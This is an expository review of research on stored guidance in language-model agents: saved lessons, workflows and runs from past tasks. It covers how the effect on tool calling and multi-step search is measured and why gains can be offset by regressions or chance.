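# Stored guidance from past runs in language-model agents: whether it improves tool use and search, and what it cannot fix

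## What stored guidance is and how its effect is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. Ordinarily it starts each task with no record of earlier ones. Some agents instead save text or code from earlier runs (a run is the full record of one attempt at a task) and read it before or during later ones. This saved text or code is called stored guidance. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same, so any change in performance comes from what the model reads.

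Researchers mostly discuss stored guidance as a form of agent memory. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this form experiential memory, meaning what an agent retains about how to do tasks, as opposed to facts about the world or a user.

### One search task and what it leaves behind

The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia lookup. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes two runs of such an agent on one question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that usually take more than one Wikipedia page to answer. The question is which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* one of the stars of *Grown-Ups* is best known for.

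In the successful run, the agent sent the query "Grown-Ups" and got an entry on a 1980 BBC television film, which listed six cast members but did not mention the sitcom. The agent then picked a name from the cast and sent a second query, "Sam Kelly". That page listed Captain Hans Geering in *'Allo 'Allo!* among Kelly's best-known roles, and the agent correctly gave that character as its answer. An earlier run began with the same query, but the agent then searched for the sitcom's title, found no exact match, and picked Gorden Kaye from the list of suggestions. It answered with Kaye's character, René Artois, which was wrong because Kaye is not in the film's cast list.

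A record of the successful run contains the question, the reasoning at each step, both queries, the text of both pages, the final answer and the verdict on it. A developer could store the whole record, called a raw run, or a distilled lesson, such as a workflow or a single sentence. A workflow is a short procedure with blanks in place of the particulars: "Search for {film}, read the cast list, search for cast members until a page mentions {series}, and answer with the role." The single sentence could be "Look up the people named on the page you have read before you try the most famous name connected with the question."

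Each choice has a drawback. A raw run preserves what happened, but most of it is clutter. According to *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, one run on a software repository takes up tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from abandoned paths. The few tokens that identify the problem are hard to pick out when the agent looks for a relevant run. Once the run is in the prompt, its length leaves less room for the agent's own reasoning. A distilled lesson is shorter but can be wrong or go out of date. In Shinn and colleagues' example, the reflection printed beside the two runs recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which is the step that produced the wrong answer, and the successful run did not follow that advice.

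Guidance can also be code. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) lists reflections, skills, scripts and retrieved runs as forms of past experience. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) turned workflows into functions that a web agent could call in one step, such as a login function that fills in two boxes and presses a button. The agent called them in only 18.5 percent of tasks. The functions were also too rigid. For example, a flight-booking function types in "New York" and continues without responding to the list of nearby airports that the site has just opened. Newer systems often store guidance in several forms. *APEx* (2026), built for research questions, keeps a workflow summary of each task, along with the task's outcome and a count of how often reusing the summary led to success. It also writes one skill document for each category of task.

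### From one run to the next prompt

Most systems record a run, judge it, distil it, store the result, recall it for a later task, and insert it into the prompt. Systems that keep raw runs skip the distilling step.

The harness, which is the software around the model that runs its loop, tools and memory, records the run. The judge then decides whether the run succeeded. It may be an answer key, a test, or another language model that returns a yes or a no. Judges make mistakes at very different rates. When Shinn and colleagues had a coding agent write its own tests, 1.4 percent of the solutions that passed were wrong on one set of Python problems and 16.3 percent were wrong on another.

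To distil, a model reads one or more runs and writes down what seems worth keeping. A prompt reproduced in *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) has a model read four runs of the same task, together with the available tools and the rules the agent must obey, choose the best run, and extract one to three items that should transfer to other tasks. It is hard to tell which parts of a run mattered. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that adapts a program to a new version of a library. It replaces an old function everywhere, breaks something else, undoes the change, writes a small local fix and reruns all the tests. The pattern of diagnosis, recovery and checking may be useful in other tasks, although the edits themselves are not. But the verdict on a run is a single label, success or failure,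 and Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that it does not show which of many actions caused the outcome. Whoever writes the lesson therefore has to guess. Their system, WikiTrace, links every lesson to the run behind it so that the agent can go back and check.

Agents usually recall stored runs by their similarity to the current task. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) convert each stored run and the current task into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and fetch the runs whose vectors are closest to the task's. Their harness can fetch runs once at the start or repeatedly as the task proceeds. It inserts the whole runs into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before everything else. When the store is small, a system can skip the selection and insert every lesson,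 as WikiTrace does.

Timing matters at this last step. According to *REM*, an agent that has already found the bug gains little from another run's solution and may be sidetracked by it, while one that has run out of ideas has more to gain. Old guidance left in the prompt also keeps influencing every later turn, so *REM* treats removing it as a separate decision.

### Four things that are not stored guidance

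Training also uses past runs, but it stores what is learned in the model's weights. Ferraz and colleagues tested stored runs and training separately, using a seven-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The success rate was 83.6 percent when the model recalled whole runs without training, and 94.1 percent when it was trained without recall. The runs came from a scripted expert, not from the agent's own attempts. If a system combines both methods and only one score is reported, readers can't tell how much of that score came from the guidance.

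Document search is easier to confuse with recall because the two often use the same machinery. Hu and colleagues note that agent memory and retrieval-augmented generation, the standard technique of fetching documents for a model to read, both use vector indexes and similarity matching, and they acknowledge that the border between them has blurred. But the two return different things. The page about Sam Kelly is a source that the search returned during the task, while the advice to look up cast members is guidance. An agent can have good guidance and a bad source, or the reverse.

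Many commercial assistants store facts about their users, such as a name, a dietary restriction or a preferred currency. These facts help the assistant stay consistent across conversations, but they contain no method for doing a task.

Compaction replaces the older part of a long session with a summary so that the agent can continue its current task. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a practical guide for developers, warns that such a summary is lossy. OpenClaw, an agent program, can prompt the model to save important information to memory files before it compacts the session. A lesson saved that way becomes stored guidance once a later run reads it.

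### Net effect, gains and regressions

The basic test is to run the same agent on the same tasks, once with stored guidance and once without. The run without guidance is the no-memory baseline. The net effect of guidance is the agent's accuracy with it minus its accuracy in the baseline.

The change in accuracy with guidance equals the gain rate minus the regression rate. A gain is a task that the agent solves only with guidance, and a regression is a task that it solves only without guidance. Suppose that of *N* tasks, *K* are solved either way, *G* are gains and *R* are regressions. The agent's accuracy is (*K* + *G*)/*N* with guidance and (*K* + *R*)/*N* without, so the difference is *G*/*N* − *R*/*N*, where *G*/*N* is the gain rate and *R*/*N* is the regression rate.

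Take an invented test of 100 tasks, of which the agent solves 60 unaided.

| | Solved with guidance | Failed with guidance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| Failed without | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 65 percent, a net effect of +5 points, because results improved on 12 tasks and got worse on 7. Someone who relied on the agent for those seven tasks is now worse off, which can't be seen from the average.

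*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) applied this method of counting to updates of image classifiers, before there were language-model agents. It used the terms positive flips and negative flips, and counted negative flips as a share of all test items, as above. Lee and colleagues use different denominators. Their Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and their Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. In the table, Gain is 12/40, or 30 percent, and Regression is 7/60, or about 11.7 percent. To recover the net effect of +5 points, each rate must be weighted by the share of tasks it applies to (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 11.7). Simply subtracting Regression from Gain gives 18.3, which is not a net effect because the two rates have different denominators.

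Outcomes also change between runs without any guidance. Yan and colleagues trained one network design twice from different random starting points. Both versions reached 78.3 percent accuracy but differed on 10.4 percent of the images. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had solved in at least two of three earlier attempts. At that rate, an unguided rerun of the invented test would lose about six of the 60 solved tasks. Guidance might be responsible for one of the seven regressions, or none, and some of the 12 gains would also be due to chance. A single pair of runs can't separate the effects of guidance from chance, so a careful study repeats the runs with and without guidance and compares the changes under guidance with the changes between two unguided runs.

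The choice of baseline can move the result just as much, as one of the early systems shows.

### Three early systems

In *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent that failed a task wrote a paragraph on what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. It kept only the last one to three reflections and carried nothing over to other tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether stored guidance helps on new tasks. Its agent practised on training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries, and stored its successful runs along with a list of general rules. A model could add or edit rules and vote them up or down; each rule started with a score of two and was deleted at zero. The agent then had one attempt at each new task. On HotpotQA it succeeded 39 percent of the time, against 28 percent for the same agent without the stored material. Part of this gain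 came from GPT-4, which wrote the rules that the weaker GPT-3.5 agent used. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own rules, the success rate was 32 percent.

Agent Workflow Memory followed in 2024. Wang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, where it started with no examples. After each task, a model judged whether the run had succeeded. Another prompt turned the runs it judged successful into workflows with placeholders such as "{product-name}". Later workflows built on earlier ones. For example, the steps for finding a place by name became the first part of a workflow for finding its zip code. The system solved 35.5 percent of tasks, compared with 23.5 percent for the best comparable published agent, an improvement of 12 points, or 51.1 percent in relative terms. But the earlier agent read web pages in two formats, while Agent Workflow Memory used only one. When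 restricted to that format, the earlier agent solved 15.0 percent of tasks, 20.5 points less than Agent Workflow Memory.

Newer models start from a much higher baseline. Lee and colleagues adapted both ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory to a model released in April 2026 and ran them on eight sets of tasks. The model averaged 79.5 percent with no memory, 81.6 with Agent Workflow Memory and 80.3 with ExpeL. This is not a full replication, because ALFWorld, which accounts for two of the eight sets, is the only benchmark reused from the two original papers. Still, ExpeL's lead of 0.8 points over no memory is smaller than the variation between repeated trials. ExpeL's effect also varied by task, with a rise of about 8 points on simulated science experiments and a fall of about 5 on one set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft.

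So it is still an open question whether guidance helps a current agent on tasks it has not seen before. The other question is which errors guidance cannot fix. For example, a lesson about cast lists can lead an agent to the page on Sam Kelly, but if that page gave the wrong role, the agent could follow the lesson perfectly and still answer wrongly.

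## With-and-without tests on tool calling

An agent uses mostly the same tools from task to task. If a tool accepts dates only in the form 2026-10-15, it will reject other forms in every task, so a note about the format should help on tasks the agent has never seen. Tool calling is therefore a likely place to find an effect of stored guidance. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ExpG, that keeps one such note for each tool.

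### How ExpG writes a note about a tool

ExpG starts with an agent's completed runs on a set of tasks. A language model judges each tool call separately, using what the agent was doing, the inputs it sent, the tool's response and the tool's schema (a machine-readable description of the tool and its inputs). The judge answers ten yes-or-no questions. Two cover whether the agent chose the right moment to call a tool and the right tool to call. Four cover whether all the required inputs were present, the tool supports the inputs given, their format was right and their values matched the context. The last four cover whether the response was informative, fitted the tool's purpose, was correct for those inputs and helped with the task. The judge ignores the tool's own report of success, because a tool can run without an error and still return something useless. It also writes two or three sentences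 of explanation.

The ten answers form a string of ones and zeros, and calls with the same string belong to the same class. A call with no faults has ten ones. Six ones followed by four zeros mean the agent chose and called the tool correctly but got a bad response.

ExpG then removes duplicate and old records. It also removes records that may have led to harmful guidance. If the average score at each of the next three points in time is lower than at the current one, it deletes the current point's records that went into the guidance. ExpG writes no note for a tool with only one record left, since a single call could easily mislead. Otherwise it uses all of the tool's records unless there are many, in which case it samples them up to a quota that depends on how much text the summarising model can read.

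The sampling rule gives every class one place, then divides the remaining places in proportion to class size, rounding down. Suppose a tool has 20 records in classes of 12, 5 and 3, and the quota is 10. After each class receives one place, seven remain. The class of 12 holds 60 percent of the records, so it gets four more (4.2 rounded down). The classes of 5 and 3 get one more each (1.75 and 1.05 rounded down). That fills nine places, and the tenth goes to the largest class, so the final sample is 6, 2 and 2. This is close to a simple proportional sample, but the guaranteed place matters more when a rare failure accounts for one record in a hundred. If there are more classes than places, ExpG takes one record from each of the largest classes until the quota is full.

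A model then summarises the sample in at most 200 words, under four headings: what the tool does, what has worked, common problems and best practice. ExpG adds figures such as the tool's success rate. One published note covers EmergencyKnowledge, a tool that looks up first aid by symptom. The agent had sent it phrases such as "fever over 100 degrees Fahrenheit" and got an error that the symptom did not exist. The note recommends plain terms such as "fever".

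In the last step, ExpG sets how strongly to word the note. By default, it adds the note to the end of the tool's description as prompt text that the agent may use selectively. If one kind of failure dominates the records, ExpG writes the note into the tool's schema, with an instruction that the agent must follow it. Wang and colleagues also tried putting all the notes at the end of the system prompt, which worked slightly worse, perhaps because the model had to look up the right note for each tool.

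A note becomes binding if the tool has at least half as many records as the quota and the largest faulty class holds at least a certain share of them. The recommended share is *K*/*Q*, the number of classes divided by the quota, which is 3/10, or 0.3, in the example. If the class of 12 is the faultless one, the tool's 20 records are well over the required five, but the largest faulty class has only 5 records. It would need 6 (0.3 × 20), so the note stays optional. The experiments used a threshold of 0.8, which would require one kind of failure to account for at least 16 of the 20 records.

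### Results on MetaTool, API-Bank and BFCL-V3

Wang and colleagues tested ExpG on three benchmarks. MetaTool (1,669 tasks) checks only whether the agent picks the right tool or tools. API-Bank (399 tasks) checks the choice of tool and its input values. BFCL-V3, the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (461 tasks), checks the form of the calls and runs them to see whether they have the right effect. On MetaTool and API-Bank, the guidance for each task came from runs on the other tasks. On BFCL-V3, it came from runs on a separate set of 1,542 training tasks.

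There were three rival methods. Few-shot prompting shows the agent past calls as examples. DRAFT rewrites a tool's documentation after trial calls. Mem0 is a general memory layer for agents, and the researchers supplied it with the agent's past tool calls. The table gives the percentage of all 2,529 tasks that each agent solved on the first try.

| Agent's model | No method | Few-shot | DRAFT | Mem0 | ExpG |
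|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 70.82 | 72.36 | 72.52 | 73.98 | 79.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.92 | 79.08 | 77.70 | 80.70 | 82.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.46 | 76.91 | 76.20 | 74.69 | 81.06 |

For GPT-5 nano, the rise of 8.5 points amounts to 215 more solved tasks: 151 in MetaTool, 49 in BFCL-V3 and 15 in API-Bank. The total therefore mostly measures tool choice, although BFCL-V3 had the largest rise in percentage terms (from 53.80 to 64.43). Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, since the averages over three runs are almost the same as the first-try scores.

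The notes helped most where tools were easy to confuse or the task was defective. On MetaTool tasks with several similar tools, accuracy rose by 16.34 points. On defective BFCL-V3 tasks, which lack information or a suitable tool, it rose by 13.09 points in single-turn tasks and 10.33 in multi-turn ones. With the notes, the agent took about 2.4 more steps on the defective multi-turn tasks, while its average on normal ones fell from 10.14 steps to 9.02.

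Some features of the design probably make the results better than a user could expect. The judge and the summariser were both Qwen3-max, a stronger model than the small agents that read the notes. When Qwen3-8B filled all three roles, its accuracy over three runs still rose by 4.9 points on MetaTool, 2.0 on API-Bank and 3.9 on BFCL-V3, roughly half of what it gained with Qwen3-max's help. MetaTool's tools cannot be run, so the judge saw the benchmark's correct answer in place of the tool's response. These answers came from tasks other than the one being tested, but a deployed agent would seldom have them at all. The BFCL-V3 test also left out every task with a tool that did not appear in at least two related tasks. The results cover new tasks that use familiar tools, so they don't show whether the notes help with new tools.

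### Which parts of ExpG matter

Wang and colleagues replaced one part of the system at a time to see what each contributes, using Qwen3-8B as the agent on BFCL-V3. On the first try, the agent solved 58.79 percent of tasks without guidance and 67.46 percent with the full system.

| Change to ExpG | First-try accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Use full runs directly, without judged records | 60.08 | 7.38 |
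| Ask a model for lessons, without the ten questions | 63.34 | 4.12 |
| Skip the summary | 63.56 | 3.90 |
| Skip the cleaning | 65.94 | 1.52 |
| Make every note binding | 63.56 | 3.90 |
| Make every note optional | 66.37 | 1.09 |

Using full runs directly removed most of the benefit and left the agent only 1.3 points above its score without guidance, though raw runs may do better in other systems. Judging each call separately and using the summary both seem to help. The evidence for the cleaning and for binding notes is much weaker. Losses of 1.52 and 1.09 points on 461 tasks amount to seven and five tasks, and differences that small could easily appear between two runs of the same system. Making every note binding was clearly worse than making every note optional.

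In one published failure, a hospital tool had accepted doctors' names with a title in every past run, because the names in that system happened to include one. The note therefore recommended always using a title such as "Dr.". When the system listed a doctor by full name without a title, the agent added one anyway and the call failed. In another case, a tool for cancelling a timed switch had a faulty schema, so no call could succeed, but the judge blamed the agent for sending the wrong device name. Wang and colleagues checked the notes for a subset of tools by hand and considered 98.7 percent of them reliable.

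In a test on MetaTool tools with varied histories, accuracy rose from 77.29 percent with no records to 82.26 percent with three and 86.70 percent with nine. Adding more records, up to 20, did not raise it further, and accuracy stayed between 84.42 and 86.22 percent. Judging and summarising added about 2.5 seconds and $0.0018 per tool call.

The improvement was smaller on MCPVerse, a harder benchmark of real-world tools, where Qwen3-32B went from 23.0 to 26.1 percent. Smaller models benefited less because they were less capable and could handle less text. Wang and colleagues left such tasks out of their main experiments to make the effect on tool use easier to see. That is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but the main results therefore come from benchmarks on which the method works well.

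### Longer tasks in simulated apps

Most of ExpG's test tasks need only a few calls, whereas tasks in the AppWorld benchmark require an average of 9.5 different functions. AppWorld simulates apps such as Spotify, Venmo and a phone, and it checks their final state instead of comparing calls with an answer key. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld to test an IBM system that extracts lessons from whole runs.

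The IBM system writes three kinds of tips. A strategy tip comes from a clean success, such as checking that a payment method exists before starting a checkout. A recovery tip comes from an error that the agent fixed. An optimization tip comes from a success that took too many steps, such as emptying a cart one item at a time when a single call would have done it. In the main version, a model divides each run into subtasks, such as logging in or fetching a long list page by page. It removes names and other particulars, groups similar subtasks from different runs and merges their tips. A lesson about logging in to Spotify can then help with a task in the phone app. Before each new task, another model call selects tips for the agent's prompt.

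GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the writer of the tips. The tips came from AppWorld's training and development tasks, and the test used tasks outside both sets. The agent completed 69.6 percent of the test tasks without tips and 73.2 percent with them. AppWorld also groups its tasks into scenarios, usually of three variants each, and counts a scenario as complete only if the agent completes all its variants. Scenario completion rose much more, from 50.0 to 64.3 percent.

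Taken together, the two scores show that the agent failed some tasks with tips that it had completed without them. The percentages for the hardest tasks correspond to 63 tasks in 21 scenarios. With tips, the agent completed 37 of these tasks instead of 34, and 10 scenarios instead of 4. Each newly completed scenario must contain at least one task that failed before, so six more completed scenarios require at least six newly completed tasks. But the total number of completed tasks rose by only three, so at least three tasks completed without tips must have failed with them. The agent still became more consistent within scenarios. It is hard to say how much of these changes was due to the tips, because Fang and colleagues report one result per setting and no variation between repeated runs.

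The results also depended on how tips were retrieved. In one version, the agent received tips from the three most similar past tasks and completed 66.7 percent of the test tasks, fewer than without any tips. A stricter similarity threshold and no limit on the number of past tasks raised this to 72.0 percent. The researchers compared these settings on the test tasks themselves, so the best result may be slightly higher than it would be on new tasks. On the easy training tasks, tips lowered the agent's score from 100 to 94.4 percent. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a later IBM report by Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), repeats the test figures and presents them as evidence of feasibility rather than a complete evaluation.

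Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on AppWorld in *Daedalus*. They ran several memory methods five times each on the same 168 test tasks. They also used τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer service for a shop, and AutomationBench, which has business tasks across several online services. Their own method, Daedalus, invents practice tasks and keeps a lesson only if the agent first fails a task and then solves it three times in a row with the lesson in its prompt. The other methods in this table learn from the benchmarks' training tasks. The figures are average success rates in percent.

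| Method | AppWorld | τ²-bench (retail) | AutomationBench (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.3 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| AutoGuide | 44.0 | 61.5 | 35.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.0 | 64.0 | 19.1 |
| ExpeL | 59.0 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| ACE | 60.5 | 70.5 | 26.3 |
| Daedalus | 60.2 | 67.5 | 36.0 |

On AppWorld, the better methods added about 15 points, far more than the standard errors of one or two points. With Daedalus, the share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs also rose from 14.9 percent to 32.1 percent. So guidance can make a fairly recent agent more accurate and more consistent on tasks it has not seen. But it can also make the agent worse. On AutomationBench, ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies from successful and failed runs, lowered the score by 12.6 points, too much to attribute to chance. ACE, which keeps an evolving playbook, lowered it by 5.4 points, which might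 be due to chance.

ExpeL helped far more here than in Lee and colleagues' test, probably in part because GPT-5.4-mini, the agent on AppWorld, started from a much lower level than their agent. Edy and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 80.6 percent of the AppWorld tasks unaided. The lessons raised its score by 3.0 to 8.3 points, depending on which models had produced them.

### MemToolAgent and closely related past tasks

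The largest improvement in this group of studies comes from *MemToolAgent* (Er, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon. The system stores the user's request, the tool calls, a verdict of correct or incorrect, and, after a failure, a short critique by a language model. When a new request arrives, the system ranks the stored entries by similarity to it and recalls those above a sudden drop in similarity, so the number of entries recalled varies by request.

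The first benchmark, WorkBench, tests agents on office tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent, accuracy was 57.56 percent without memory and 85.06 percent with MemToolAgent. A ReAct agent without stored guidance reached 65.94 percent, so a better agent loop alone might account for about 8 points of the 27.5-point gain.

WorkBench generates ten requests from each template, and Er and colleagues used one of the ten to fill the memory, so every test task had a near-copy there. One test task asked the agent to draw a chart of website visits if the number had exceeded 21. The memory held a critique of an earlier request of the same form, in which the agent had drawn the chart even though the condition was not met. With this critique in its prompt, the agent correctly drew no chart. Analytics tasks like this one make up a fifth of the test but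 account for nearly half of the additional successes (73 of 151). Their accuracy rose from 18.52 to 86.11 percent, which suggests that a few repeated mistakes explain much of the total gain.

Memory helped less when the stored requests were not near-copies of the test requests. Without critiques, overall accuracy was 63.39 percent when a model invented the stored requests from the tool descriptions, compared with 69.76 percent when they came from the test templates. On tasks that span several apps, the invented requests lowered accuracy from 57.67 percent without memory to 54.50 percent. The benefit was also smaller with a newer model. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 67.94 to 83.06 percent, a gain of 15 points, compared with 27.5 points for the older model.

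PEToolBench tests whether an agent chooses the tool a particular user prefers. MemToolAgent chose correctly in 82 percent of cases, while the memory systems Mem0 and A-MEM both did so in 70 percent. The comparison used only 50 requests, so the difference is six requests. All the MemToolAgent results come from single runs.

The third benchmark, NESTFUL, has tasks in which the output of one call becomes the input of the next. The memory was built from 500 tasks and tested on 500 others. With memory, the agent produced exactly the expected sequence of calls in 30.4 percent of tasks, up from 15.6 percent, and its calls led to the right final answer in 70.2 percent, up from 51.2 percent. But when the same model had extra time to reason instead of memory, it got the right answer in 66.1 percent of tasks, only 4.1 points fewer, while matching the expected sequence in just 16.9 percent. Much of the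 advantage in matching sequences therefore came from following the benchmark's conventions. The model also had to read more than four times as much text with memory, though it produced much less than with extended reasoning.

In these studies, stored guidance helps an agent choose between similar tools, give them correctly formatted inputs and avoid repeating mistakes. It helps most when the agent performs only modestly without it and the new task resembles earlier ones.

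### Why a correct call can still give a wrong answer

MetaTool and API-Bank test only the tool call, while AppWorld checks whether the agent has made the right changes to a set of simulated apps. To answer a research question, an agent that calls a tool correctly must also receive the right information and draw the right conclusion from it.

Some calls look correct and get a normal response even though the tool did not process them as intended. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commercial service for finding people by job and company size. A search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times. When the company size was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the limit and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no limit.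 An agent could easily report the zero or the 160,884 as fact.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that led to such failures. The models noticed the problem in 12 percent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 percent they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in 12 percent they made up a figure. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's schema reduced the models' use of wrong terms from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. A stored note with the accepted terms might work just as well, but someone or something first has to discover them. A judge may mistake an empty result for a search with no matches. ExpG did catch one such case, in which a tool for finding hospital appointments kept returning "No appointments found", and produced a note to treat that result as inconclusive. This is a partial remedy because it does not supply the missing appointment.

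In other cases the agent makes the right call but gets an incomplete response. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 biological databases and other scientific tools that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. They confirmed 91 failures in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or altered without any warning. Of these, 52 were in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the software that connects those interfaces to the agent. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely a peptide is to damage red blood cells, but the interface that agents use leaves this out. An agent could call that interface correctly and still recommend a peptide without knowing of the risk. The researchers chose test cases where they already suspected a problem, so the count does not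 show how often such failures occur in normal use.

Even when a tool returns a complete response, the agent still has to choose from the results. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item a person is referring to in conversation. Several models made almost no tool errors, with rates of 0.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5 mini. The benchmark therefore divides the remaining failures into cases where the right item never appeared in the search results and cases where it appeared but the agent chose another.

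## With-and-without tests on multi-step search

A tool that rejects a badly formatted date usually returns an error that tells the agent what to fix. A search engine returns results whether the query was good or bad, and the agent has to work out from them what to search for next. *FINDER* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical question, which asks when a certain country became independent. The clues are that one of its official languages is a creole, that more than half of its people were under 25, and that a former head of state shared a first name with a popular Disney character. The answer is Vanuatu, which became independent on 30 July 1980. The agent has to identify the country before it can look up the date. If it settles on another country with a creole language, every later query will return accurate information about the wrong country.

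Errors therefore build up across steps. If a question takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, it will answer 59 percent of such questions (0.9⁵). A lesson that makes one step perfect raises this to 66 percent, while one that lifts every step to 95 percent raises it to 77 percent. General advice on searching could thus have a large effect, if it works.

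The studies use several benchmarks. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are multi-hop question sets like HotpotQA. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty for agents that can search the web, read documents and run code. Its successor, Gaia2, tests agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The studies also use WebArena, the set of tasks on simulated websites mentioned earlier. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so all agents search the same material.

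### Lessons from eight simulated worlds

Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested whether lessons carry over to new data. The Gaia2 benchmark divides its tasks among separate worlds, which have the same apps but different contacts, files and calendar events. The agent, GPT-5-mini, attempted 244 tasks in eight worlds, once each. Of these, 132 required finding information in the apps and 112 required carrying out a series of actions. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short analysis and a rule. For example, after a task in which it had tried to send an email to people's names, it wrote a rule to look up the addresses in the contacts app first.

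The test used two new worlds, with 28 search tasks and 48 execution tasks. For each task, GPT-5.2 picked the 20 most relevant lessons, and the harness put them in the system prompt. Facts about people in the first eight worlds would be useless here, so any benefit had to come from knowing how to work with the apps. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

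| Method | Search | Execution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.6 | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| Raw runs | 51.2 | 41.7 | 46.4 |
| ExpeL | 56.0 | 45.8 | 50.9 |
| AutoGuide | 61.9 | 39.6 | 50.8 |
| Experiential Reflective Learning | 60.7 | 51.4 | 56.1 |

With the new method, the agent scored 7.8 points higher overall than it did with no memory, and 7.1 points higher on search. The method mostly made the agent more consistent. The share of search tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 10.6 points, while the share it solved at least once rose less. The lessons added about 20,000 tokens to the prompt at every turn, which raised total model costs by 40 percent.

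The method also depended on knowing which attempts had succeeded. When the agent had to judge this itself, it was right 70 percent of the time, and the overall success rate with lessons fell to 51.2 percent. This was still 2.9 points above the rate without memory.

### How much 28 tasks can show

A gain of 7.1 points on 28 tasks means the agent solved two more tasks. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, its measured accuracy on *N* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to be from the true rate. With *p* near 0.5 and *N* = 28, the standard error is about 9 points. For the difference between two accuracies measured on separate sets of 28 tasks, it is about 13 points. In such a test, lessons with no effect would still appear to raise accuracy by 7 points or more nearly 30% of the time.

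Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty by an amount that depends on its source. Allard and colleagues ran each search task three times, so the two-task difference is six more successes in 84 attempts (51 instead of 45). If every task were a coin toss for the agent, 84 attempts would be as informative as 84 tasks, and the standard error of one accuracy would fall to about 5 points. If the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the second and third runs would only repeat the first. The standard error would then remain at 9 points, because all the uncertainty would come from which 28 tasks are in the test. For real agents, the standard error is somewhere between these two values.

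A paired comparison accounts for the choice of tasks more directly, because both agents attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. For one run with guidance and one without, the standard error of the net effect is √((*g* + *r* − (*g* − *r*)²)/*N*), where *g* is the gain rate, *r* is the regression rate and *N* is the number of tasks. Two gains and no regressions in 28 tasks give a standard error of about 5 points. Eight gains and six regressions give the same net effect, but with a standard error of about 13 points.

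Even two gains with no regressions would be weak evidence that guidance helps. If guidance has no effect, a changed result is as likely to be a regression as a gain, so two changes would both be gains one time in four. Six changes would all be gains only one time in 64.

Allard and colleagues do not report gains and regressions, but their other results suggest that the search score is unstable. One variant selected lessons by vector similarity and scored 57.1 percent on search with one lesson, 44.1 with two and 57.1 with three. It is hard to see why a second lesson would do so much harm and a third would undo it. The search score was 67.9 percent with lessons from failures alone and 47.6 percent with lessons from successes alone. Part of that gap may be real, since a failed search shows the agent what to avoid, but confirming this would take a larger test. The overall improvement is more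 credible than the search result alone because the execution tasks, which are more numerous, improved by a similar amount.

### ReasoningBank on websites and on GAIA

ReasoningBank, which lowered the score on business tasks in Edy and colleagues' tests, was originally designed for web and coding agents. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (*ReasoningBank*, 2025) wanted agents to learn during use, without an answer key. After each task, a language model judges whether the run succeeded and then, under a separate prompt, extracts several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The lessons include strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, the system retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks.

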